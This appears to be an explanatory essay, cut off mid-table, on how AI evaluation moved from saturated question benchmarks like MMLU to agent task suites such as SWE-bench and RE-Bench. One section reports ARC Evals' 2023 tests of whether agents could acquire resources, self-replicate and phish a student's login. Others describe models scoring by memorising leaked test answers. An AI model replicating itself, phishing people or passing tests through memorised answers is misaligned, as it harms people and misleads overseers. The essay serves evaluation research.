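# From benchmark scores to long tasks: how the measurement of AI capability changed from 2023 to 2026

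## What a benchmark score measures, and when it stops being informative

Researchers compare AI models mostly by testing them, usually on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring every model on the same scale. In 2023 the items were mostly questions, and a company announcing a new model would report the percentage it answered correctly. By late 2026 much of the emphasis had shifted to tasks that take skilled people hours or weeks, samples of paid work, and records of what AI systems finish inside companies. The main reason is that the question sets no longer distinguished between frontier models (the most capable models at a given date). MMLU is the clearest example of how this happens to a benchmark.

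### MMLU from 2020 to 2025

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented MMLU as a test of what a model had learned from reading much of the internet. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam, and 14,079 of them form the test. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In one, a man's blood calcium drops after surgeons remove his thyroid, and the model must identify which damaged vessel explains the drop.

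Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. To test OpenAI's GPT-3, the researchers put up to five solved examples before each question and took the letter from A to D to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The score is the percentage of answers that match the answer key. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while three smaller versions scored no better than guessing.

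To make such a score meaningful, test builders usually supply a human baseline, which measures how well or how fast skilled people do the same items. MMLU's baseline was rough. Crowd workers hired online scored 34.5%, and the expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used strong candidates' marks in the original exams where they could find them, and made an educated guess where they could not.

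GPT-3 left a lot of headroom, meaning the part of a benchmark that the best current models still fail, but later models quickly closed most of that gap. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022, already above the 63.4% that forecasters had expected for June 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-3.5 at 70.0% and GPT-4 at 86.4%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* put GPT-4.1 at 90.2% in April 2025, slightly below the company's earlier reasoning model o1 at 91.8%. The score rose 42.5 points in the two and a half years between GPT-3's result and GPT-4's, but only 5.4 points from GPT-4 to o1. The top score in OpenAI's public results table, *simple-evals*, is 93.3%, for o3 at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI stopped adding new models to that table in July 2025.

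The scores on this curve come from different testing procedures. GPT-3 and Chinchilla were given solved examples first, whereas *simple-evals* gives none and lets the model reason in writing before it answers. The same table lists three dated versions of GPT-4o at 87.2%, 88.7% and 85.7%, and the newest has the lowest score. These differences matter little when interpreting a rise from 44% to 86%, but they matter a good deal for a rise from 88% to 90%.

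### Why the ceiling is near 93%

A model that knew everything would still not score 100% on MMLU, because some of the questions are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. MMLU's real ceiling is therefore usually given as about 93.5%.

The faults vary by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 had the wrong answer marked as correct. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In one logic question, one formula is marked correct and another wrong, although they differ only by a redundant pair of brackets.

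A perfectly informed model might score a few points above the 93.5% ceiling, though, because an expert can sometimes get the mark on most kinds of faulty question. Gema and colleagues found that the key gives a wrong answer for 1.42% of questions, and a model that knows the right answer will be marked wrong on those. Another 1.54% have more than one right answer, so an expert will often pick the one in the key. About 2.9% have unclear wording or options, where an expert can often guess what the examiner meant, and 0.62% have no right answer at all. A model that had memorised the key could score higher still. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which may be a sign of memorisation, since models should do worse on faulty questions.

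Memorisation of this sort results from contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. MMLU is exposed to it because its questions came from the open web and were then published there as a public dataset. It is hard to say how much this inflates scores. OpenAI estimated in 2023 that about 0.6% of MMLU had leaked into GPT-4's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a rate of 13.8% among 513 sampled questions, based on a search for matching wording, and estimates the resulting gain at roughly three to five points, depending on the field. The methods differ, so the two rates don't show that contamination grew twentyfold. The same study reworded 100 questions to refer to their subject indirectly, and the accuracy of six models fell by 7 points on average and by almost 20 in law and in ethics. Those two large drops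 rest on a small number of questions each, and indirect questions may simply be harder, but a model that understood the material should not lose 20 points because a question was reworded.

An obvious way to protect a test against leaks is to keep the questions secret. On 27 July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers never see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Even on a secret test, models can still get better at the task until scores have no room left to rise.

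### How large a gap has to be

Near the ceiling the gaps between models are small, and small gaps run into sampling noise. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its builders could have asked, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the size of that wobble when each answer is simply right or wrong:

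$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Here *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. For a score of 90% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the true score could plausibly lie between 86% and 94%.

Suppose two models score 88% and 93% on such a test, with standard errors of 2.3 and 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.9 points. The five-point gap is therefore 1.7 standard errors, below the conventional 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. On the published percentages alone, nobody can reliably say which model is better. Tests of this size are common. HumanEval, for example, a well-known set of Python exercises, has 164 problems.

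When the individual answers are available, Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because most of the noise comes from items that are easy for both or hard for both, and that part cancels out. In the example, the models got 176 and 186 questions right. The gap passes the conventional threshold if they disagree on 26 questions or fewer (for example, 18 that only the better model solved and 8 that only the other did), but not if they disagree on 40. Announcements of new models rarely include the data needed to check this.

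A model that scores 93% on the 200 questions did better on them than one that scores 88%, but it may not do better on similar questions. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the particular questions in a benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider universe of questions like them. NIST's statisticians tested 22 models and found pairs that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People who quote a score almost always mean generalized accuracy, because they need models for questions outside the benchmark. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, re-analysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

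The spread of top scores on MMLU is too wide to be explained by random noise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and suggests that the differences could be random. With 14,079 questions, however, the standard error at 90% is only a quarter of a point. Related questions can make the real figure larger (Miller found a threefold increase on one reading test, where many questions share a passage), but even three quarters of a point would not explain a five-point spread. MMLU stopped being informative because scores neared its ceiling. The remaining differences between top scores are statistically real, but they reflect a mix of knowledge, prompt format, leaked items and chance matches with errors in the answer key.

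A benchmark is generally called saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models, usually because their scores are near its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires both that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores approach the highest level yet observed. If the top models have similar scores far below any plausible ceiling, the benchmark has only "stagnated", and a new kind of model may widen the differences again. The definition doesn't depend on matching human performance, because two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

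Akhtar and colleagues also turn the idea into an index. They divide the gap between the first and the fifth model by its standard error, call the result *R*, and compute exp(−*R*²). The index is near 1 when the differences between the five models are within the noise and near 0 when the models are well apart. By default, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. MMLU then counts as about 119 questions. If its first and fifth models scored 93% and 91%, the index would be 0.72, which they class as high saturation. With the full question count, it would be practically zero. They report that the ranking of benchmarks barely changes between the two settings, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stay in the same saturation band. The index is therefore better for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated than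 for deciding whether a particular one has stopped being informative.

### From questions to jobs

Benchmark designers responded to saturation by writing harder questions and by changing the kind of test. Between 2023 and 2026, the test items, the unit of measurement and the grader all changed.

Benchmark items changed from questions to longer tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a bug, and has to write the fix. One reply is seldom enough, so the model works as an agent, which means it takes many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser and uses the results to decide what to do next. The software around the model, called a scaffold, supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score therefore measures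 the model and the scaffold together. The score also depends on the computer the agent runs on. When Anthropic kept the model, scaffold and command-line tasks the same and changed only the computing resources allowed, the success rate rose as the resources increased.

Question sets also have this problem, but to a lesser degree. GPT-4o's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from about 46% to 54% when OpenAI used a model instead of a simple text-matching rule to extract the final answers. Agent tests have many more such settings, and a percentage alone doesn't show which ones were used.

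The unit of measurement changed from the percentage of items answered correctly to quantities that have meaning outside the test. Percentages from different benchmarks can't be converted into one another. Lee points out that Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, is harder, but no one can say by how much. Human working time provides a common scale, which the research group METR uses for its measure. Results can also be expressed in money. OpenAI reported GPT-4.1's result on a software benchmark called SWE-Lancer as $176,000, with the percentage (35.1%) in brackets. A third unit is the share of a model's work that people keep. The coding company Windsurf has an internal benchmark that, according to OpenAI, tracks how often reviewers accept a code change the first time they see it.

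Grading moved from answer keys to automated tests, experts or users. In SWE-bench Verified, a program runs the project's own tests, and a repair passes if the tests that failed before now pass and no others break. Such checks are cheap and repeatable, and they measure the outcome rather than the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, when an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should check for the reservation in the airline's database. When no program can judge the result, as with a research report, evaluators use people or a second model with written criteria. Models are cheaper but need to be calibrated against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

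Jobs also require reliability, which a single percentage doesn't show. An agent that succeeds on three attempts in four has a 98% chance of completing a task at least once in three tries, but only a 42% chance of completing it all three times. The 98% is the relevant figure for a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, but an airline's customers need the agent to succeed every time.

Despite these differences, a task suite, which is a benchmark whose items are jobs to carry out, has MMLU's problems in new forms. Some items are faulty. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line jobs, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader checked only one location. In another suite, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected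 answer. Scores also tend to be noisier, because jobs take more work to build than questions and suites are therefore smaller. At a score of 80%, the standard error on SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems is 1.8 points, about seven times MMLU's at 90%.

Task suites saturate too. According to Anthropic, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) advise builders to aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10% for frontier models, and they consider a benchmark that starts at 80% already useless. Even METR's suite, whose longest tasks took people about 30 hours, was close to saturating by April 2026, in Lee's judgment.

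## How quickly question-and-answer benchmarks saturate

Saturation is common, but the evidence that it is speeding up is weaker, and the evidence on what causes it is weaker still. Pessimists argue that models now saturate benchmarks faster than people can write new ones. The host of a podcast by the research group Epoch AI put this argument to two colleagues who build benchmarks, saying that most new tests saturate within months, very good ones last a year or two, and some now cost millions of dollars to make. If so, the scores on any one test cover too short a period to track progress, and nobody can convert them into scores on the test that replaces it.

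### Surveys of many benchmarks

Early plateaus were common before ChatGPT. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues gathered results on 3,765 benchmarks for language and image processing from Papers With Code, a public repository. They used an algorithm to sort the 1,079 curves with enough data, each tracing the best result on a benchmark over time, into three groups by shape. In 460 curves the best result rose steadily, in 378 it came close to its final level early and then hardly moved, and in 241 it stayed flat for a long time before jumping.

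Scores on a benchmark can level off because the test is saturated, because methods have stopped improving, or because researchers have lost interest, and the curve looks the same in each case. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. This is partly due to missing data, since Ott and colleagues estimate that the repository held only about a third of all record-setting results. Even so, a new benchmark in the 2010s was probably more likely to be neglected than to become saturated.

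Akhtar and colleagues applied the saturation index described above to 60 language-model benchmarks that companies still report. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 evaluation reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large developers. They kept the text-only ones that had clear scoring and current results and appeared in at least five reports, then added others to cover missing types of test. Of the 60, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation.

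That count is probably too high. The index treats a benchmark as if it had far fewer problems than it does, which makes real gaps look like noise. LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,000 programming problems in the study's data, gets 0.77, but with the full number of problems the 3.9-point gap between its first and fifth models is 2.9 standard errors, a clear difference by the usual test. The index also ignores how high the scores are. LiveBench gets 0.99 because its top five models are within 1.1 points of each other, but they score around 79%, so by the study's own definition it has only stagnated. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, is saturated by any definition, with the best model at 99.2% and the fifth at 98.2%.

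The study also compared the benchmarks' properties, and age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend is not statistically significant, and the gap should be much larger if all benchmarks saturated at the same steady rate. Newer benchmarks may be saturating faster, or the older ones that companies still report may be those that were slowest to saturate. The second explanation is plausible because the study only included benchmarks that appeared in five reports, but neither can be ruled out from these data.

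The link between benchmark size and the index comes partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. If a benchmark with an index of 0.70 had four times as many questions and every model kept its score, its index would fall to 0.49. Large tests do separate models better, but the correlation is not evidence that models take longer to master them.

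Who wrote the questions also seems to matter. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, although crowdsourced ones tend to be older, which makes the comparison difficult. One of the study's examples of a durable expert-written benchmark is ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, but by November 2026 models had solved nearly all of its second version.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no measurable difference. The evidence is strongest for answer format. The 28 benchmarks with fixed options were about as saturated as the 31 that ask for a free answer, and the two groups are of similar age. English-only benchmarks looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they are also 16 months older on average. The finding that attracts the most attention, that hiding test questions doesn't help, rests on only four benchmarks with hidden questions, too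 few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Five life spans

Experts wrote the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, the usual example of a durable question set. Several other experts reviewed each question, and specialists in other fields tried them, to make sure that a chemistry question, for example, was hard for a physicist. When GPQA appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 38.8% on its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. By late 2025, in the scores that Akhtar and colleagues collected, xAI's Grok 4 had 87.7% and the fifth-placed model 82.9%. Their data list 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, but it has 198. The gap between the two models is therefore 1.4 standard errors rather than 2.3, so the published percentages can't reliably rank the top five. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated".

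Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, appeared in January 2025, when leading models scored under 10%. Akhtar and colleagues give it as an example of low saturation. They report an 11.4-point gap between the first and fifth models and the gap's standard error, which together imply scores of about 38% and 26%. (Scores of 74% and 62% would also fit, but no model had scored that high.) Counting all 2,500 questions, the gap is almost nine standard errors. So after roughly a year, the exam still had plenty of headroom and clearly separated the best models. But those scores predate the models that nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, so they are a poor guide to how much headroom remains.

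FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, has tiers ranging from undergraduate to research level. When it launched in November 2024, models solved under 2% of the problems. Its builders worked hard to make it last, but the host of the Epoch AI podcast described it as approaching saturation within one or two years.

The fastest rises have come on the ARC-AGI tests. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to the paper that introduced the test. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to results cited in a review of the model, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Small teams made similar progress in a yearly contest whose winning systems run without internet access.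 *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the contest's private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games whose rules and goals are not stated. People can solve all of them, and frontier models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026. Whether it was saturated by September 2026 depended on the setup. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that month, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. At medium reasoning effort, the standard score fell to 38.6%, while the adapted score stayed at 98.4%.

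By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup. ARC-AGI-3 was therefore saturated within six months with the adapted scaffold, but after eight months it still separates the leading models with the standard one. It is less clear what the standard setup measures, because if a model can finish the games when it keeps its own reasoning, much of its shortfall reflects how well it manages with written notes. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports an even larger effect from its own scaffold, which raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's test of its own product, but the result is consistent with ARC Prize's figures.

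GPQA saturated in two years, ARC-AGI-2 in about 20 months and ARC-AGI-3, in its adapted form, in six months. These times get shorter, but three benchmarks are a very small sample, and fast saturation is not new. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019, within 18 months. MMLU, which came out a year later, took longer to saturate.

### What fills a benchmark up

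A rising score can have at least four causes: the models have become more capable, the answers have leaked, developers have trained or engineered for the test, or the items were too easy to begin with. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of how a test item loses its value:

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

Here *d* is how well the item separates frontier models, *θ* is its difficulty, and *c* is the capability of the best models on the same scale. The function *φ* is highest when *θ* equals *c*, because an item that all models or no models can solve doesn't help to rank them. The term *z* runs from 0 to 1 and covers leaked answers and training aimed at the test.

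Suppose *φ* is a bell curve, exp(−(*θ* − *c*)²), and an item starts exactly at the frontier. It loses half its value if *z* rises to 0.5, or if the models improve by 0.83 units and nobody has leaked the item or trained for it. A benchmark score can't show which of these happened.

Further tests can, at least in principle, distinguish between leaked answers, training for the format and easy questions as explanations for high scores. If models do equally well on fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty, leaked answers don't explain their scores. Training for the format is harder to detect because it also helps with fresh questions in that format, but models trained this way should do worse on a test of the same skill in a different format. If the questions were too easy, scores should be high from the start.

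Models initially scored low on GPQA and the two ARC tests, so these benchmarks were not too easy when they appeared. A benchmark can also saturate quickly if most of its items require the same missing ability, because a model that acquires it will solve most of them at once. That may be part of what happened with ARC-AGI-3, where every game requires the player to explore, work out the rules and find the goal.

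Leaked test answers seem to explain little of the large rises in scores. On MMLU, leaks accounted for an estimated three to five points of a rise of almost 50. Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known problem for MATH-500 but record no known data problems for GPQA Diamond. LiveBench's builders update it regularly to keep answers from leaking, but its top scores still bunched together. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tests models on unpublished games, although a company's servers necessarily handle the games during the test.

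Work aimed at the test is a more likely explanation for the ARC scores. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest system built on an open model, which he compressed to fit on limited hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs that turn input grids into output grids, and another step checks and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the agent tries short sequences of moves and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and those it has ruled out. On the contest's public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22% for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% for ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's in the standard setup, though the two systems may not have played the same games.

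Engineering for a particular test can evidently make up for a large difference in general ability, since the compressed open model is clearly the less capable of the two. This isn't the same as cheating, because Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and keeping a record of confirmed and rejected hypotheses would help an agent in many other tasks.

The best sign of real gains is that many benchmarks have saturated together after a change in how models work. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, counts three such waves on the Epoch AI podcast: easier language tasks around the time of GPT-4, mathematics tests when reasoning models such as o1 arrived, and programming tasks once coding agents began to work. Leaked questions would tend to affect individual tests at different times. The pattern doesn't rule out targeted training, because developers do aim at whole subjects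 such as mathematics, but training that raises scores across a whole subject is close to what people mean by a real gain. None of these studies measures how much each of the four causes contributed to a benchmark's rising scores, and for most benchmarks nobody has written the matched fresh questions needed to do so.

### The reply to the pessimists

Burnham thinks the pessimists have over-reacted to the latest wave. His main counterexample is GPQA, which predates reasoning models. Scores jumped when o1 appeared in 2024, but in his judgment GPQA wasn't saturated until the winter of 2025, about two years after launch. He credits its expensive reviewing for this. He also grants that some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks saturated as soon as o1 appeared. GPQA shows that a question set can remain useful after a change of method, but it is the most durable of the recent examples, so it is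 weak evidence of how long the average new benchmark will last.

He also argues that a saturated benchmark still has some use, because even a test that models complete on the day of its release replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. This seems right. GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 shows that a model can do puzzles of that kind, which was an open question in 2025. But a saturated benchmark gives only a lower bound on capability. It can't show how far above that bound a model is, or whether next year's model has improved, which is what people want from a measure of progress.

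There is more disagreement about cost. Tom Adamczewski, who develops new benchmarks at Epoch AI, accepts that they will keep getting more expensive but expects them to become more valuable too, because it matters more what a powerful system can do than what a weak one can. He points out that if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests considering benchmark costs as a percentage of AI companies' revenue.

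Esposito and Zhang are less hopeful. They argue that the cost of a useful new item rises ever more steeply as models improve, because fewer and fewer people can write one. This is an assumption of their model, which they support with data from micro1, a platform for expert labour, on the higher pay that the scarcest evaluators command. But high pay for experts doesn't show that costs will outrun the value of the results. They also argue that benchmarks are a public good, and that builders invest too little in them because they capture only a fraction of the benefit to everyone who relies on a valid score. This second argument is harder to answer, because even if Adamczewski is right that good benchmarks will be worth their price, as he may well be, there could still be too few of them if the people who benefit don't pay.

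Models may pass even a well-funded benchmark before it is ready if it takes six months to build. This has partly happened to Adamczewski's benchmark of long programming jobs, as models can already do many of the early tasks he created for it. Burnham suggests publishing a small, hard sample first and dropping the project if models solve it. Adamczewski adds that much of the work can be done in parallel and that AI now helps with it. When pressed for a number, he guessed that AI doubles his speed, but noted that people are bad at judging this. But for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate set of unsolved mathematics problems, Burnham says the bottleneck is thinking of suitable problems, which models aren't very good at.

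Even those who are optimistic about benchmarks mostly accept that question-and-answer tests saturate quickly. By May 2026, Epoch AI considered the usual kind of reasoning test obsolete. Such tests use text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which human experts can do within hours and models can't. Epoch AI advises giving up at least one of those conditions, and the easiest to drop is the restriction to text. At a staff retreat, its researchers laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA piece, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part is first used. The top models scored around 40% on this test, which people seem to finish in well under half an hour. Images still leave room for inexpensive question sets like this one, but less than it appears, because visual reasoning is also improving fast. The other options, which take more time and money, are tasks that last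 much longer, work that only experts can judge, and problems that no human has solved.

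## 2023 and 2024: the first tests of agents doing jobs

Evaluators began giving models jobs in 2023, when a safety group wanted to find out whether a model could act on its own. Tests made up of questions can't show this. A model may correctly explain how to rent a server and install software on it, but still get stuck when the installation fails and it has to work out why. Benchmark saturation was not the main reason for the new tests, as GPT-4 could still have scored somewhat higher on MMLU.

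### ARC Evals' twelve tasks

The group was ARC Evals, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now independent under the name METR. It published an update on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and its first public report later that year. The report concerns what the group called "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that a model acquires money and computers, makes copies of itself and copes with new obstacles. The researchers chose 12 tasks such that a model unable to do almost all of them would be unlikely to manage this. A model that passed all 12 might still be unable to replicate.

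In the easiest task, the agent had to search a computer's files for a password. Tasks of medium difficulty included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and working out how to use an online phone service to call a number and say a given phrase. The hardest tasks included fine-tuning an open model to handle longer texts and stealing a student's login details with a fake email.

ARC Evals built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude, and a person watched them work and could intervene. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. A student volunteered as the victim in the email task. A GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the student's name and designed an unconvincing login page, which it never got online because it kept clicking the wrong element on a web host's site. ARC Evals concluded that casual users of these models probably couldn't build dangerous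 agents.

That conclusion was reasonable for 2023, but it applied only to these models with these scaffolds. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and harmless, completed three more of the tasks than an earlier version, although none of that training was aimed at the tasks. METR faced the same difficulty when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. The model did no better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities.

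The 2023 results also lacked a human comparison. A reader asked in the comments how long a human programmer would take with the same restricted tools. METR later designed two task suites, RE-Bench and HCAST, for that kind of comparison.

Other researchers were testing agents on ordinary computer work. WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites from four common domains. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), the best GPT-4 agent completed 10.59% of WebArena's tasks. GAIA, also from 2023, asks questions that people might ask an assistant, and answering them requires browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In OSWorld, from 2024, the agent operates programs on a desktop computer.

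Tests like these need simulated computers, tools for the agent, a grader and records of each run, and at first many groups built their own. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Inspect keeps the tasks, the agent and the scoring rule separate, so another group can rerun a test and change only the model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later found that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

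### How SWE-bench works

It takes a lot of work to invent realistic jobs. For the benchmark they describe in *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues instead used jobs that programmers had already finished. Their source was GitHub, a site where programmers store code, report problems as "issues" and submit changes as "pull requests". A SWE-bench task has four steps:

1. The evaluators restore a software project to its state just before someone fixed a real issue.
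2. The model receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the project's code (438,000 lines on average).
3. It writes a patch, a file that lists the lines to change.
4. A program applies the patch and runs the project's tests, which the model hasn't seen. The patch must fix the failing ones and break no others.

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. The original fixes changed only 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change.

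When the benchmark launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had to write each patch in one reply, using files chosen by a keyword search. It couldn't open files or run code, so it was not working as an agent. In one of the settings tested, the search missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2's score rose to 4.8%, and when they also hid most of the irrelevant code, it reached 5.9%. Poor search therefore explains only part of the low score.

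Better scaffolds made a larger difference. On an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold to 28.3% with a newer one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Some of the rapid early progress on SWE-bench therefore came from the software around the models. By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of the full set.

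El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, judges a benchmark by whether a system that solved it would make people more productive. SWE-bench does much better by this standard than a set of exam questions, because fixing bugs is everyday work. But a project's maintainers may still reject a patch that passes the tests.

### The Verified subset, and why OpenAI dropped it

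Some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible. In one, the model received a bug report about a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the repaired function to display a warning word for word, but the wording came from a discussion that was not included in what the model received.

OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for flaws. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to exclude it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so for SWE-bench Verified.

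GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set with the best scaffold, compared with 16% on the original. The increase was partly due to the new set's larger share of short tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

Scores then climbed quickly. *Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2025), part of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that the best SWE-bench result rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. The 4.4% is not the score from the benchmark's launch. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier.

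That month OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores, and it advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

The evidence on faulty tests comes from an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that demanded a detail the description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name. In other cases, the original pull request had fixed several issues and the tests covered all of them, but the description mentioned only one.

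The 59.4% applies only to problems selected because a strong model had trouble with them, but that is still about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no fair attempt could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

A model that has memorized the original fix can score above such a ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about six points of its score. On one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning when the project had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification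 number.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks and answers in training, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much contamination raised their overall scores. Jimenez and colleagues had checked for contamination in 2023 and found that most models did about as well on issues from before 2023 as on later ones. They had also pointed out that SWE-bench could keep adding new issues that models hadn't seen, but Verified lacks that protection because it is a fixed, public list of 500 issues.

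OpenAI now recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It found less contamination in that benchmark and no model that could reproduce a complete fix word for word. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed", but it still runs 484 of the 500 tasks and upgraded its scaffold for them in February 2026.

SWE-bench Verified would be a poor measure of how well agents do long jobs even if all its tests were sound. The developers estimated that 196 of its tasks take under 15 minutes and only 45 take more than an hour, but nobody timed people doing the work.

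### RE-Bench: agents against researchers

By late 2024 METR had become more interested in whether AI could automate AI research, because a model that improved AI systems might lead to rapid gains in many other abilities. It built RE-Bench to test this. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded that December, Neev Parikh of METR explains that METR wanted tasks on which a newcomer would make some measurable progress quickly but not reach the maximum score in eight hours. It also wanted tasks whose solutions were not available online and that needed no more than eight GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

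RE-Bench has seven environments, each with its own computer, starting materials and goal. The descriptions below follow *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

| Environment | Job | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing its behaviour | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write GPU code that computes running totals | Running time on 100 billion inputs |
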